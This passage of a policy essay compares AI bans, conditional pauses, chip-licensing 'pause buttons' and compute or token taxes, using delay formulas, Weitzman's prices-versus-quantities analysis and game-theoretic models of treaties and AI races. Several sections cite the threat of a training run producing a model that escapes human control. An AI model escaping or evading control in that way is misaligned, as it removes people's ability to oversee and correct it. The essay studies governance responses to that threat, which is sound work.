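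The first two stages require little of governments and could be useful even if nothing followed. A government's willingness to agree to them would therefore be weak evidence that it would accept the fourth.

### Stopping only when tests show danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which states would have to stop a project only if it proved too dangerous. Oversight would begin at once for any model above a compute threshold, which they leave for later research to set. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, would examine these models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Signing this treaty would commit a government to much less than signing an outright ban, since it might never have to stop a project.

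It also requires agreement on what the tests show, and the tests are not good enough yet. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's results significantly, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's point that the results are hard to interpret. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a bioweapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to help either. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one.

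Until such tests exist, many results will be inconclusive, and the treaty would need a rule for those cases. The proposal is ambiguous about what should happen in them. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause applies when an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development could continue after an inconclusive result.

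Secrecy may also limit each institute to closely examining models developed in its own country, so China would have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized run.

Scher and colleagues' more basic objection to waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If the warning comes after training, the dangerous model already exists, and governments must also control its use.

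### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose instead to make forbidden training technically impossible. One mechanism in their "Compute Pause Button" is a license that lets each chip perform a set number of operations. The chip would then slow down or stop until an authority renewed the license. The authority could pause AI development by not renewing the licenses.

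The paper compares its system to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold the tax before they pay wages, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. Licensed chips would work like withholding by preventing most violations in advance. The same counter could presumably also measure compute for a tax, so the two proposals could share much of their infrastructure.

The licenses would limit individual chips, though, while the danger comes from training runs that combine many of them. If each license allowed 10²¹ FLOP, a developer could use a thousand licensed chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding any chip's allowance, so the authority would still need to know which chips were working together. Licensing through the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, according to research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, but a well-funded developer might tamper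 with it. Secure hardware for enforcing the licenses would take several years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger for a pause, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would instead use general tests to adjust the compute limit, with an expert panel lowering it when a new model matched an older one's results with less compute. This is a sensible way to measure how fast training is becoming more efficient, but the limit would still keep falling.

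### Is stopping easier than regulating?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that people who think a stop is too hard to enforce should expect other kinds of regulation to be harder. He compares ways to reduce the danger to an acceptable level and deliberately leaves out politics. He uses "stopping AI" to mean dismantling the supply chain for AI chips, which goes much further than the 2025 draft.

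He argues that if some AI stays legal, governments need to know where all the chips are, even as factories keep making more, and what the chips are doing. They also have to agree on which uses are safe, and each side has a reason to favor tests that its own models will pass. Any of these judgments could cause the treaty to collapse, and most of them would be unnecessary if nobody had AI chips.

Cheating would also take longer without the chips. A state with plenty of legal chips could start a forbidden project immediately and become a threat within months, or even days if it only had to modify an existing model. If it had to rebuild the chip industry first, other states would probably have years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues agree, and estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their draft treaty still allows the chips because they want people to go on benefiting from existing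 AI.

A reader of Krueger's post replied that China and the United States are much more likely to agree on safety standards than on ending the production of advanced chips. The reader also expects that a pause would leave AI development to rogue actors and secret projects, while safety standards would keep it in visible companies.

Krueger doesn't discuss taxes, but his reasoning partly counters the claim that a tax is easier because it requires less. A compute tax needs a rate, exemptions and a definition of AI, so it involves more decisions than a rule that nobody may have AI chips. But hidden compute, like a country that doesn't join, does much less damage to a tax than to a ban. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost a tax office only the revenue from those chips, but under a ban it could complete a training run 100 times the size of the draft's limit in about 12 days.

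A modest tax is therefore easier to enforce than a ban because it is meant to achieve less. A tax high enough to prevent dangerous training would in effect be a ban, and governments that wanted to impose such a tax would face most of the problems that Krueger describes. His argument is a good objection to the idea that a tax could achieve the same result as a ban with less effort.

It doesn't show that states would agree to a ban or join one, because he leaves out those political questions. Dismantling the supply chain would mean asking Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to close part of their most important industries, while a tax would leave those industries in business.

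### Objections and replies

The 2025 draft is least able to constrain the two countries that would run it. If China suspected the United States of secretly training a forbidden model, it could request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States could block it. The United States could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. China could still impose sanctions or, in the worst case, attack a nuclear-armed rival.

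Scher and colleagues reply that each country would rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, and that leaders who understood the danger would see a race as a loss for everyone. They also mention stronger safeguards they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. These switches would answer the objection better than anything in the draft, but it is hard to imagine either military accepting them.

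Another objection is that a ban would give up too much. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, put sensitive information at risk, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the risk of extinction outweighs these losses. That is convincing if the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%, but someone who thinks it is one in a million would see the treaty as sacrificing a great deal for very little benefit.

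Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the current race is worse in this respect, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is true only if someone manages to control it, which they doubt.

The ban has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. But they argue that nobody can safely test those methods on a superintelligence in advance, so the record would have to come from weaker systems, and experts could disagree indefinitely about whether it was good enough. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place.

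Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long it will take to solve the alignment problem, and that leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment research went well. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also accept that the treaty may not last long enough. Leaders who came to suspect a secret project might have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

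## How much an AI tax would slow development

A modest AI tax would restrain developers less than a ban would. How much less depends mainly on how fast AI gets cheaper, since developers can afford a project that the tax had made too expensive once costs fall enough to offset the tax.

### A simple estimate of the delay

Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor g each year, and a developer will go ahead once the cost fits its budget. A tax at rate t multiplies the cost by 1 + t. The developer then has to wait d extra years, until the fall in cost has made up for the tax:

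(1 + t) / gᵈ = 1, so d = ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A 100% tax doubles the cost, so if g = 3, the delay is 0.69 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A 900% tax makes the cost ten times as high, so if g = 10, the delay is exactly one year.

The best current guess for g is higher than either number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 10 by 1.49 gives a g of about 15.

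| Fall in cost per year (g) | Basis | 10% tax | 100% tax | 900% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Low end of Epoch AI's range, with cheaper chips | 1 month | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Round number for comparison | 15 days | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 15× | Best guess, with cheaper chips | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 75× | High end of the range, with cheaper chips | 8 days | 1.9 months | 6.4 months |

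These values of g are uncertain, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use and models soon score too high on researchers' tests for the results to distinguish them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft treaty, gets its much higher figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability. But the delay is inversely proportional to the logarithm of g, so a tenfold error, from 10 to 100, only halves it.

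The formula assumes full pass-through, meaning the developer bears the whole tax. If chip sellers cut their prices to keep customers, the delay is shorter.

It also assumes that the developer's total spending, including the tax, stays the same. But the cost of training the largest models has been rising 3.5× a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If budgets kept growing by a factor of b each year despite the tax, the delay would be ln(1 + t) / ln(gb) years. With g = 15 and b = 3.5, a 100% tax would delay a capability by two months and a 900% tax by seven.

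A tax could also slow development more than the formula predicts if it made investors less willing to increase their spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. This length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, partly because the experiments that improve algorithms also need compute. Slower growth in compute would then delay distant milestones more than near ones. The model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute, which many supporters of a ban fear most.

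Some algorithmic improvements also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If much of g comes from improvements like this, a tax that keeps training runs small would also reduce g.

### Why a constant tax is not enough

Under the simple formula, a constant tax delays every milestone by the same amount, and AI then improves as fast as before. Halving the pace when g = 15 would require the ratio of the taxed price to the pre-tax price to grow by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, each year. The tax rate would be about 290% after one year, 1,400% after two and 5,700% after three.

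Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short. Delaying a capability by five years would require a tax rate of about 24,000% if g = 3 and about 76 million percent if g = 15, and nobody would pay either rate.

A fixed cap on training compute also weakens as software improves, but it delays development longer than any realistic tax because it is much stricter. Suppose a capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴, a thousandth of that. If better software alone cuts the compute required tenfold each year, developers can legally reach that capability after three years.

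A tax on tokens would slow development even less, because it doesn't apply to training. It would delay when a given use of AI becomes affordable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a 10% token tax would delay affordability by about two to three weeks. An older Epoch AI study found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, which would make the delay even shorter.

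However, Gundlach and colleagues also find that the cost of running the best models has been rising 3× to 18× a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. Customers who accept such increases are unlikely to be deterred by another 10%. A token tax might still slow development by reducing the revenue that companies invest in new models.

### How much safety a delay buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger that accumulates each month a model is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a stronger model. Taking the same steps more slowly doesn't make them safer, and it adds months in which existing models could cause harm. A slowdown therefore reduces the total danger only if safety research improves enough in the meantime.

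Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. To keep the danger below roughly 1% a month, safety research would have to halve it almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company devoted all its compute to safety.

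By that measure, the three months gained from a 100% tax are worth about one halving, and the ten months gained from a 900% tax are worth about three and a half. Even this overstates the tax's benefit, because the tax wouldn't require the company to spend any of that time on safety. A ban wouldn't either, but it could allow many more months for safety work. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the figures are useful mainly for showing that a few months could be far too little.

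Making compute more expensive could make developers less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which developers divide their spending between performance and safety. Among evenly matched developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only if performance scales faster than safety.

### Prices and quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by Weitzman, sets out the standard way economists choose between a tax and a limit. It starts from the fact that a regulator who knew exactly how firms would respond could set a tax that led them to the same output as a limit. The choice matters because the regulator doesn't know firms' costs. It can tax each unit without knowing how many units firms will produce, or limit the number of units without knowing what the limit will cost.

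Let q be the amount of AI development that companies give up, B(q) the value of the harm this prevents, and C(q) what it costs them. The expected advantage of a tax over a limit is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises. It is positive. B″ is how fast the benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is negative because the first units given up prevent the most harm. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the cost of giving up one more unit. A tax is better if Δ is positive, which happens when C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″.

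Suppose σ² = 4 and C″ = 2. If harm rises fairly steadily, so that B″ = −1, then Δ = 0.5 and the tax is better. If harm rises sharply around the chosen level, so that B″ = −10, then Δ = −4 and the limit is better.

Under a tax, firms give up less AI if doing so turns out to be more expensive than the regulator expected. This is sensible when each additional unit of AI does about the same harm, but it could be disastrous when one more unit crosses a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but might not attract enough of them. Ordering the flights would get everyone out, though it would waste some money.

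#### Jobs

A tax suits the problem of job displacement fairly well. If AI replaces 1,010,000 workers instead of 1,000,000, the extra harm is probably similar to the harm from any other 10,000 layoffs. Employers also differ greatly in how much they gain from AI, and officials can't know each one's costs. Weitzman shows that a price has a greater advantage when there are many independent producers, because those who can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. The case for a tax is weaker if unemployment could suddenly overwhelm a welfare system, because the harm would then jump.

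#### Catastrophes

Catastrophic risk favors a limit over a tax. One training run might produce a model that escapes human control, even if a run half its size would produce nothing dangerous. There are also only a few leading developers, and they use similar technology, so a tax has less scope to shift cuts to the developers that can make them most cheaply.

A tax would have another disadvantage if the most valuable training runs were also the most dangerous. Developers facing the tax would then drop the small, unprofitable runs and keep the one most likely to produce superintelligence. In Weitzman's model, a limit gains an advantage over a tax when restraint tends to be most expensive where it prevents the most harm.

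Misjudging a tax's effect could matter more for AI than for carbon dioxide, because one new AI model could change the danger much more abruptly than a few years of emissions. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that economists strongly favor taxing carbon dioxide because the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere. A few years of emissions add little to that stock, so it hardly matters if emissions under a tax are slightly higher or lower than planned.

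The argument for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units of compute, each extra unit in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm then rises steadily, which removes much of the formula's support for a limit. But a risk that rises steadily can still be unacceptable. If governments valued avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, the right tax would be $10 trillion per unit, which no developer could pay. The formula also assumes smooth curves and fairly small errors about cost, so it is only a rough guide to a disaster that happens all at once.

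Governments may worry about different harms, which would make a treaty difficult. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each jurisdiction should choose between a tax and a limit by the same rule, using its own benefits and costs, even when jurisdictions respond strategically to one another. Under that rule, a government worried mainly about jobs would prefer a tax, and one worried mainly about losing control of AI would prefer a limit.

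### The first developer does most of the harm

Pigou's tax works well for pollution because a thousand cars do about a thousand times as much damage as one. For some AI dangers, the first developer to reach a capability may do most of the damage, and later developers with similar models may add much less.

Suppose states tax training at $1 billion per 10²⁶ FLOP. The first developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP to reach a dangerous capability and pays $10 billion. Training then becomes more efficient, and twenty others reach the same capability with 10²⁶ FLOP each. Together they pay $20 billion, twice as much as the first developer, although the danger already existed. The tax therefore undercharges the first run and overcharges the later ones.

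States could instead charge developers according to how far a new model goes beyond the best existing one. This would target the advances the tax is meant to slow, but the tax would still have to exceed what the developer expected to gain by being first, which could be enormous. Tax authorities would also need to know how good the best existing model was, even if a company was keeping it secret.

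*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* favors a training tax that rises faster than the compute a run uses. If the tax rose with the square of the compute, the tax on the first developer's run would be 100 times that on each later run, compared with ten times under the flat charge. The post criticizes a fixed charge per model request because it would encourage companies to build the most powerful models possible to make each request worth the charge.

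The objection is strongest when the danger is a model escaping control. It is weaker for misuse, because every additional developer has weights that someone could steal and safeguards that could fail. A flat charge would at least discourage some later developers from building similar models.

### A cap with a tax below it

States can combine a tax with limits on quantity. Weitzman notes that a well-chosen combination does at least as well as either alone, because a regulator could always set it to act as a pure tax or a pure limit.

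Calero's 2026 post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes such a combination for AI. Governments would cap the total compute each company can use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, they would charge a progressive tax, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

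For example, suppose a company's full allowance of research compute costs $10 billion. The first half is free of tax, the next quarter carries a 100% tax and the last quarter a 400% tax. A company that uses its full allowance pays $2.5 billion in tax on the third quarter and $10 billion on the last. It will use the last quarter only for research worth at least five times what the compute costs. The tax makes companies drop their least valuable research first, while the cap prevents even the richest company from buying more than its allowance.

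Calero targets research because it produces most improvements in algorithms. Final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year. Limiting research would reduce g in the delay formula. A thousandfold fall in cost takes three years if g = 10, but five years if g = 4. This delay keeps growing, unlike the delay from a constant tax.

Calero thinks the slowdown should also come when AI is advanced enough to make safety research useful but is not yet dangerous. A short pause before then might achieve nothing, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies could catch up quickly, perhaps racing through the period when more time would have helped most. Calero therefore prefers limits that rise slowly. Companies could also earn a higher limit by showing that they could manage faster progress safely.

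The tax would slow development less over time, because companies would be willing to pay more as AI became more capable. Calero sees this partly as an advantage because it relieves some of the pressure to break the rules. Evasion is a bigger problem, since a company could record research as customer use or split itself into several companies, each with its own allowance. A cap on each company would also slow the leaders more than their followers, which could leave more companies close to a dangerous capability at the same time.

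This combination would slow development much more than a tax alone, but AI would still advance. Calero accepts that a full pause might be better if harm jumps suddenly without reliable warning signs, which is close to what Scher and colleagues believe. The proposal would lack some of the simplicity that makes a tax attractive, since states would have to agree on two caps, a tax schedule and a definition of research.

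To address job losses, Calero would tax the use of AI at a rate that rises with the model's capability. This makes sense only if more capable models are more likely to replace workers than to help them. The rate would also have to stay low enough that businesses don't switch to models they can download and run themselves.

### A tax that follows wages

AI could raise or lower wages, so a tax rate chosen now could be badly wrong. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026), Choi and Connell extend a standard economic model of automation to compare policies under both possibilities. A fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI instead makes workers more productive, and a fixed subsidy has the opposite problem.

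One proposal would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies its proponents compare, only this one makes people better off in both cases. To put it into practice, they would first tax labor and capital equally. They would then add a national sales tax on AI use, with an independent labor-market body adjusting the rate according to real wages or unemployment caused by AI. The rate could be negative, in which case the government would pay part of the cost of using AI.

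This is a good way to deal with uncertainty about jobs if the independent body can tell which wage changes AI has caused. It would be a poor substitute for a ban, because wages could keep rising until shortly before a model became dangerous, and the government would be subsidizing AI all that time.

Tying the tax to wages would also make a common rate difficult. If wages fell in France while they rose in South Korea, France would tax AI use and South Korea would subsidize it. States could agree on the formula and let the rates differ, but a government that wanted its industries to adopt AI quickly would have a reason to overstate wage growth.

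## What game theory says about which states would join

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers keeping it to leaving. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show which agreements are self-enforcing. This depends on what each state gains from the others' restraint, which differs greatly between a tax and a ban.

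### Why the stable group is small

The standard theory comes from environmental economics. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models states that each choose whether to restrain themselves. Suppose there are ten equal states. A state that restrains itself loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If z states restrain themselves, each of them gets 2z − 5 and each of the others gets 2z.

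A state acting alone would spend 5 to get 2, so it does nothing. If all ten restrained themselves, each would get 15.

Suppose some of the states sign a treaty and decide together whether its members will restrain themselves. With two members, each would lose 1 by restraining itself, so they wouldn't do it, but with three, each would gain 1, so they would. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. A fourth state would get 6 by staying out but only 3 by joining, so it stays out.

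| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

Only the group of three is stable. Each state outside it gains six times as much as each member, because outsiders get the same benefit and pay nothing. Together, the ten states gain 45 out of a possible 150.

The stable group is the smallest one whose members gain from restraint, so it grows as the benefit from each state's restraint shrinks. If that benefit were 0.55 to every state instead of 2, a group of nine would lose from restraint, so all ten would stay in. But full cooperation would then be worth only 0.5 to each of them. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among the world's 200 or so states only when they have little to gain from it. Economists have since found conditions that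 allow large groups even when the gains are large, so Barrett's conclusion is only a general tendency.

Barrett also argues that getting states to join is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep states in the treaty will also deter them from cheating. This assumes that other members notice the cheating, which is much less certain for a hidden training run than for a formal withdrawal.

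### Penalties for staying out

A state that joins an existing group of three or more gives up 5 and gains 2 from its own restraint, for a net loss of 3. Joining becomes worthwhile if members penalize outsiders by more than 3.

In practice each member would set its own tariff, so the penalty would grow with the group. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5, three members impose a cost of 1.5, which is too little to make it join, while seven impose 3.5, which is enough. Groups of three and ten are both stable, and the difficulty is getting from three to seven. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* compares joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing.

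*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies this idea to carbon dioxide. Without penalties on outsiders, the only stable groups are those that cut emissions very little, but a small tariff on outsiders can sustain a large group. No country has to pay the tariff if they all join.

The example with ten states assumes that tariffs cost the members nothing and that outsiders don't retaliate. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. An AI tax club without the United States would be threatening a country that has already responded to digital services taxes by threatening tariffs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop states outside it from buying AI chips, a penalty those states would find harder to impose in return. That would work well against a state that imports its chips, but less well against China, which makes some of its own.

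### Who gains by staying out

Barrett's model fits some AI taxes much better than others. Whatever other states do, a country with no AI companies can raise revenue by taxing its residents' use of AI, so it has little reason to free-ride.

By contrast, a state that levies a compute tax to slow AI down bears the cost itself but shares the benefit of slower development with everyone. Outsiders may also attract the data centers that members drive away. If that were worth an extra 1 to an outsider in the example, the penalty would have to exceed 4 instead of 3.

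The benefits of a ban don't grow steadily as states join, because one remaining developer can defeat its purpose. Suppose only two states can build superintelligence, and each loses 5 by halting but gains 20 only if both halt. A state that left would avoid the loss of 5 but give up the gain of 20, so neither would leave. Neither state has a reason to free-ride in this example, but it omits what a state might gain by being the only one to continue.

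Most other states have no advanced AI, so they would lose little at first under a ban. They would give up the chance to build it later and accept inspections in return for safety and access to chips.

### One common price

States also have to agree on how much restraint to require. Weitzman argued that a common price on carbon dioxide would be easier to negotiate than a separate limit for each country, as did the economist Peter Cramton and several colleagues. A common price is a single number, while separate limits require a number for every country, and each government wants a loose one for itself. With a common price, each government also keeps the revenue it collects, so negotiators don't have to share out valuable emission permits.

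The main advantage of a common price is that a state can't negotiate a lower price for itself without lowering everyone else's. In the ten-state example, a state negotiating its own limit would lose 5 and gain 2 from an extra unit of restraint, so it would refuse. If all ten states had to accept the extra unit together, each would still lose 5 but gain 20.

A common price also lets governments choose their own policy. Nordhaus, quoted in *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, suggests that some countries could use a carbon tax and others a cap-and-trade system, which limits emissions and lets companies trade permits.

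The argument applies only partly to an AI tax. The reciprocity works for any common rate. But while a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, tokens and hours of computing vary, so states would have to agree on a tax base before they could negotiate a single rate. Keeping the revenue appeals to every state that has users to tax, but if the tax were collected at chip factories, most states would have no revenue to keep.

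Simplicity is a weak reason to prefer a tax, because a ban also has a single common rule. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to every training run in the world, so states wouldn't have to bargain over national quotas. If a state accepted a stricter limit, its rivals would be bound by it too.

Compared with a ban, a tax has the advantages of raising money and allowing compromise. If some states want a 2% rate and others 10%, they can settle on 4% and still collect something. Under a ban, however, a compromise on the compute limit might permit the training that its supporters fear.

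But a common price doesn't keep anyone in the treaty. When all ten states are in, each gets 15 but could still get 18 by leaving. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes the same problem with a related scheme, in which countries promise to match one another's cuts. If they are free to break those promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and every country does what it would have done alone.

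Barrett thinks negotiators worry too much about dividing the effort, which he considers easier than enforcing the agreement. He criticizes the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases for concentrating on targets and timetables instead of on securing participation. The common-price argument is therefore better evidence that states could agree on a text than that they would stay in the treaty. Economists have tested the argument in laboratory negotiations.

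### Inspections that reveal too much

An arms race costs both sides money, yet states rarely agree to avoid one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this mainly to monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, they might learn about the state's other weapons or find targets to attack.

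This can prevent an agreement that both sides want. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state. A state that cheats gets 30 if nobody notices and nothing if inspectors catch it, so inspectors have to catch at least two thirds of cheating to deter it. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 8, each state still gains 2 from the treaty. If the secrets are worth 12, each state loses 2. Changing the inspections wouldn't help, because lighter ones would fail to deter cheating and heavier ones would expose even more secrets.

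Another difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states don't want to limit the valuable civilian uses of a technology that also has military ones. AI has many of both. The same data center may serve online shoppers and military planners, so an inspector who looks closely enough to rule out forbidden training may also learn what the military is working on.

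A revenue tax could avoid most of this problem by exempting military computing, which would cost the treasury fairly little. A ban couldn't allow that exemption, because a government could then continue the most dangerous projects by calling them military. Tax inspectors would also look mainly at invoices, which contain more commercial secrets than military ones. A compute tax would be more intrusive because someone would have to measure what the chips do.

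### When fear of catastrophe stops a race

In Barrett's model, a state that restrains itself bears only the cost of that restraint. A government that stops building advanced AI may also fear that a rival will continue and dominate it. Models of an AI race include both this fear and the danger that the winner will lose control of its AI.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has one of the simplest. If neither of two rivals builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one builds it while the other holds back, it gains W with probability 1 − p and causes a catastrophe that costs it D with probability p. It prefers to hold back as well if

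pD > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, a mutual halt is stable at any risk of catastrophe above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the halt is stable at any risk above 1%. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect these thresholds, because nobody loses while both sides hold back.

Below that level of risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Above it, each side prefers to stop if the other stops but to build if the other builds, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

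The smaller the risk of catastrophe, the more a state needs to trust its rival before agreeing to a halt. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the risk is 11%, it has to be about 90% sure. Good inspections therefore matter most when the expected loss from catastrophe is only slightly larger than the expected gain from winning.

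Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Two states each choose between careful and accelerated development. The one that gets there first receives A and the other B, and acceleration by either costs both of them c. If x is a careful state's chance of beating an accelerating one, mutual care is stable when

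c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the shared cost has to exceed 24. In a game with many rounds, care is also easier to sustain if AGI is far off, because the steady returns from cooperation then matter more. But somebody always builds AGI in this model, so the model is better evidence for an agreement to go slowly than for a ban.

#### Leaders and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing is safe but slower. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

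C > (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is how much better winning is than losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. r is the 15% risk, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

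| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C > 1.6 | C > 1.6 | C > 8.9 |
| 73% | C > 0.4 | C > 2.8 | C > 4.3 |
| 88% | always | C > 3.6 | C > 1.4 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. In the last row, if C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. In this model, China would be harder to persuade to pause than the United States as long as China is behind.

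More uncertainty and a smaller prize both make joining more attractive. Either doubling the uncertainty (σ) or cutting the prize (W) to 0.7 lowers the threshold for evenly matched states from 1.6 to about 0.8.

These thresholds are probably too low for a long ban, because a pausing state in the model can still win later with safe AI. If a halt removed that chance, the LessWrong formula would apply. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe would then have to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good for a state to prefer halting. Roussel and colleagues also expect that having more than two competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

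*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a more hostile game in which the United States and China do best by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

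### Why fear might not stop it

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In this model AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

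The catastrophe term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever V > I/π, however large D is.

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, states deploy AGI once its value (V) reaches 12.5, although they should expect a loss until it reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At V = 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 14, which is less than the 20 the follower expects to lose.

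Tan's model differs from the others in what each state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that a rival will deploy if the state doesn't, so waiting prevents nothing. But if both states stopped at V = 20, each would get zero, and neither would want to break the halt because it would lose 14. Since voluntary pauses leave the payoffs unchanged, Tan doubts they would work. That is a good reason to doubt a pause nobody can check, but in this range it isn't a reason to reject one that both sides trust.

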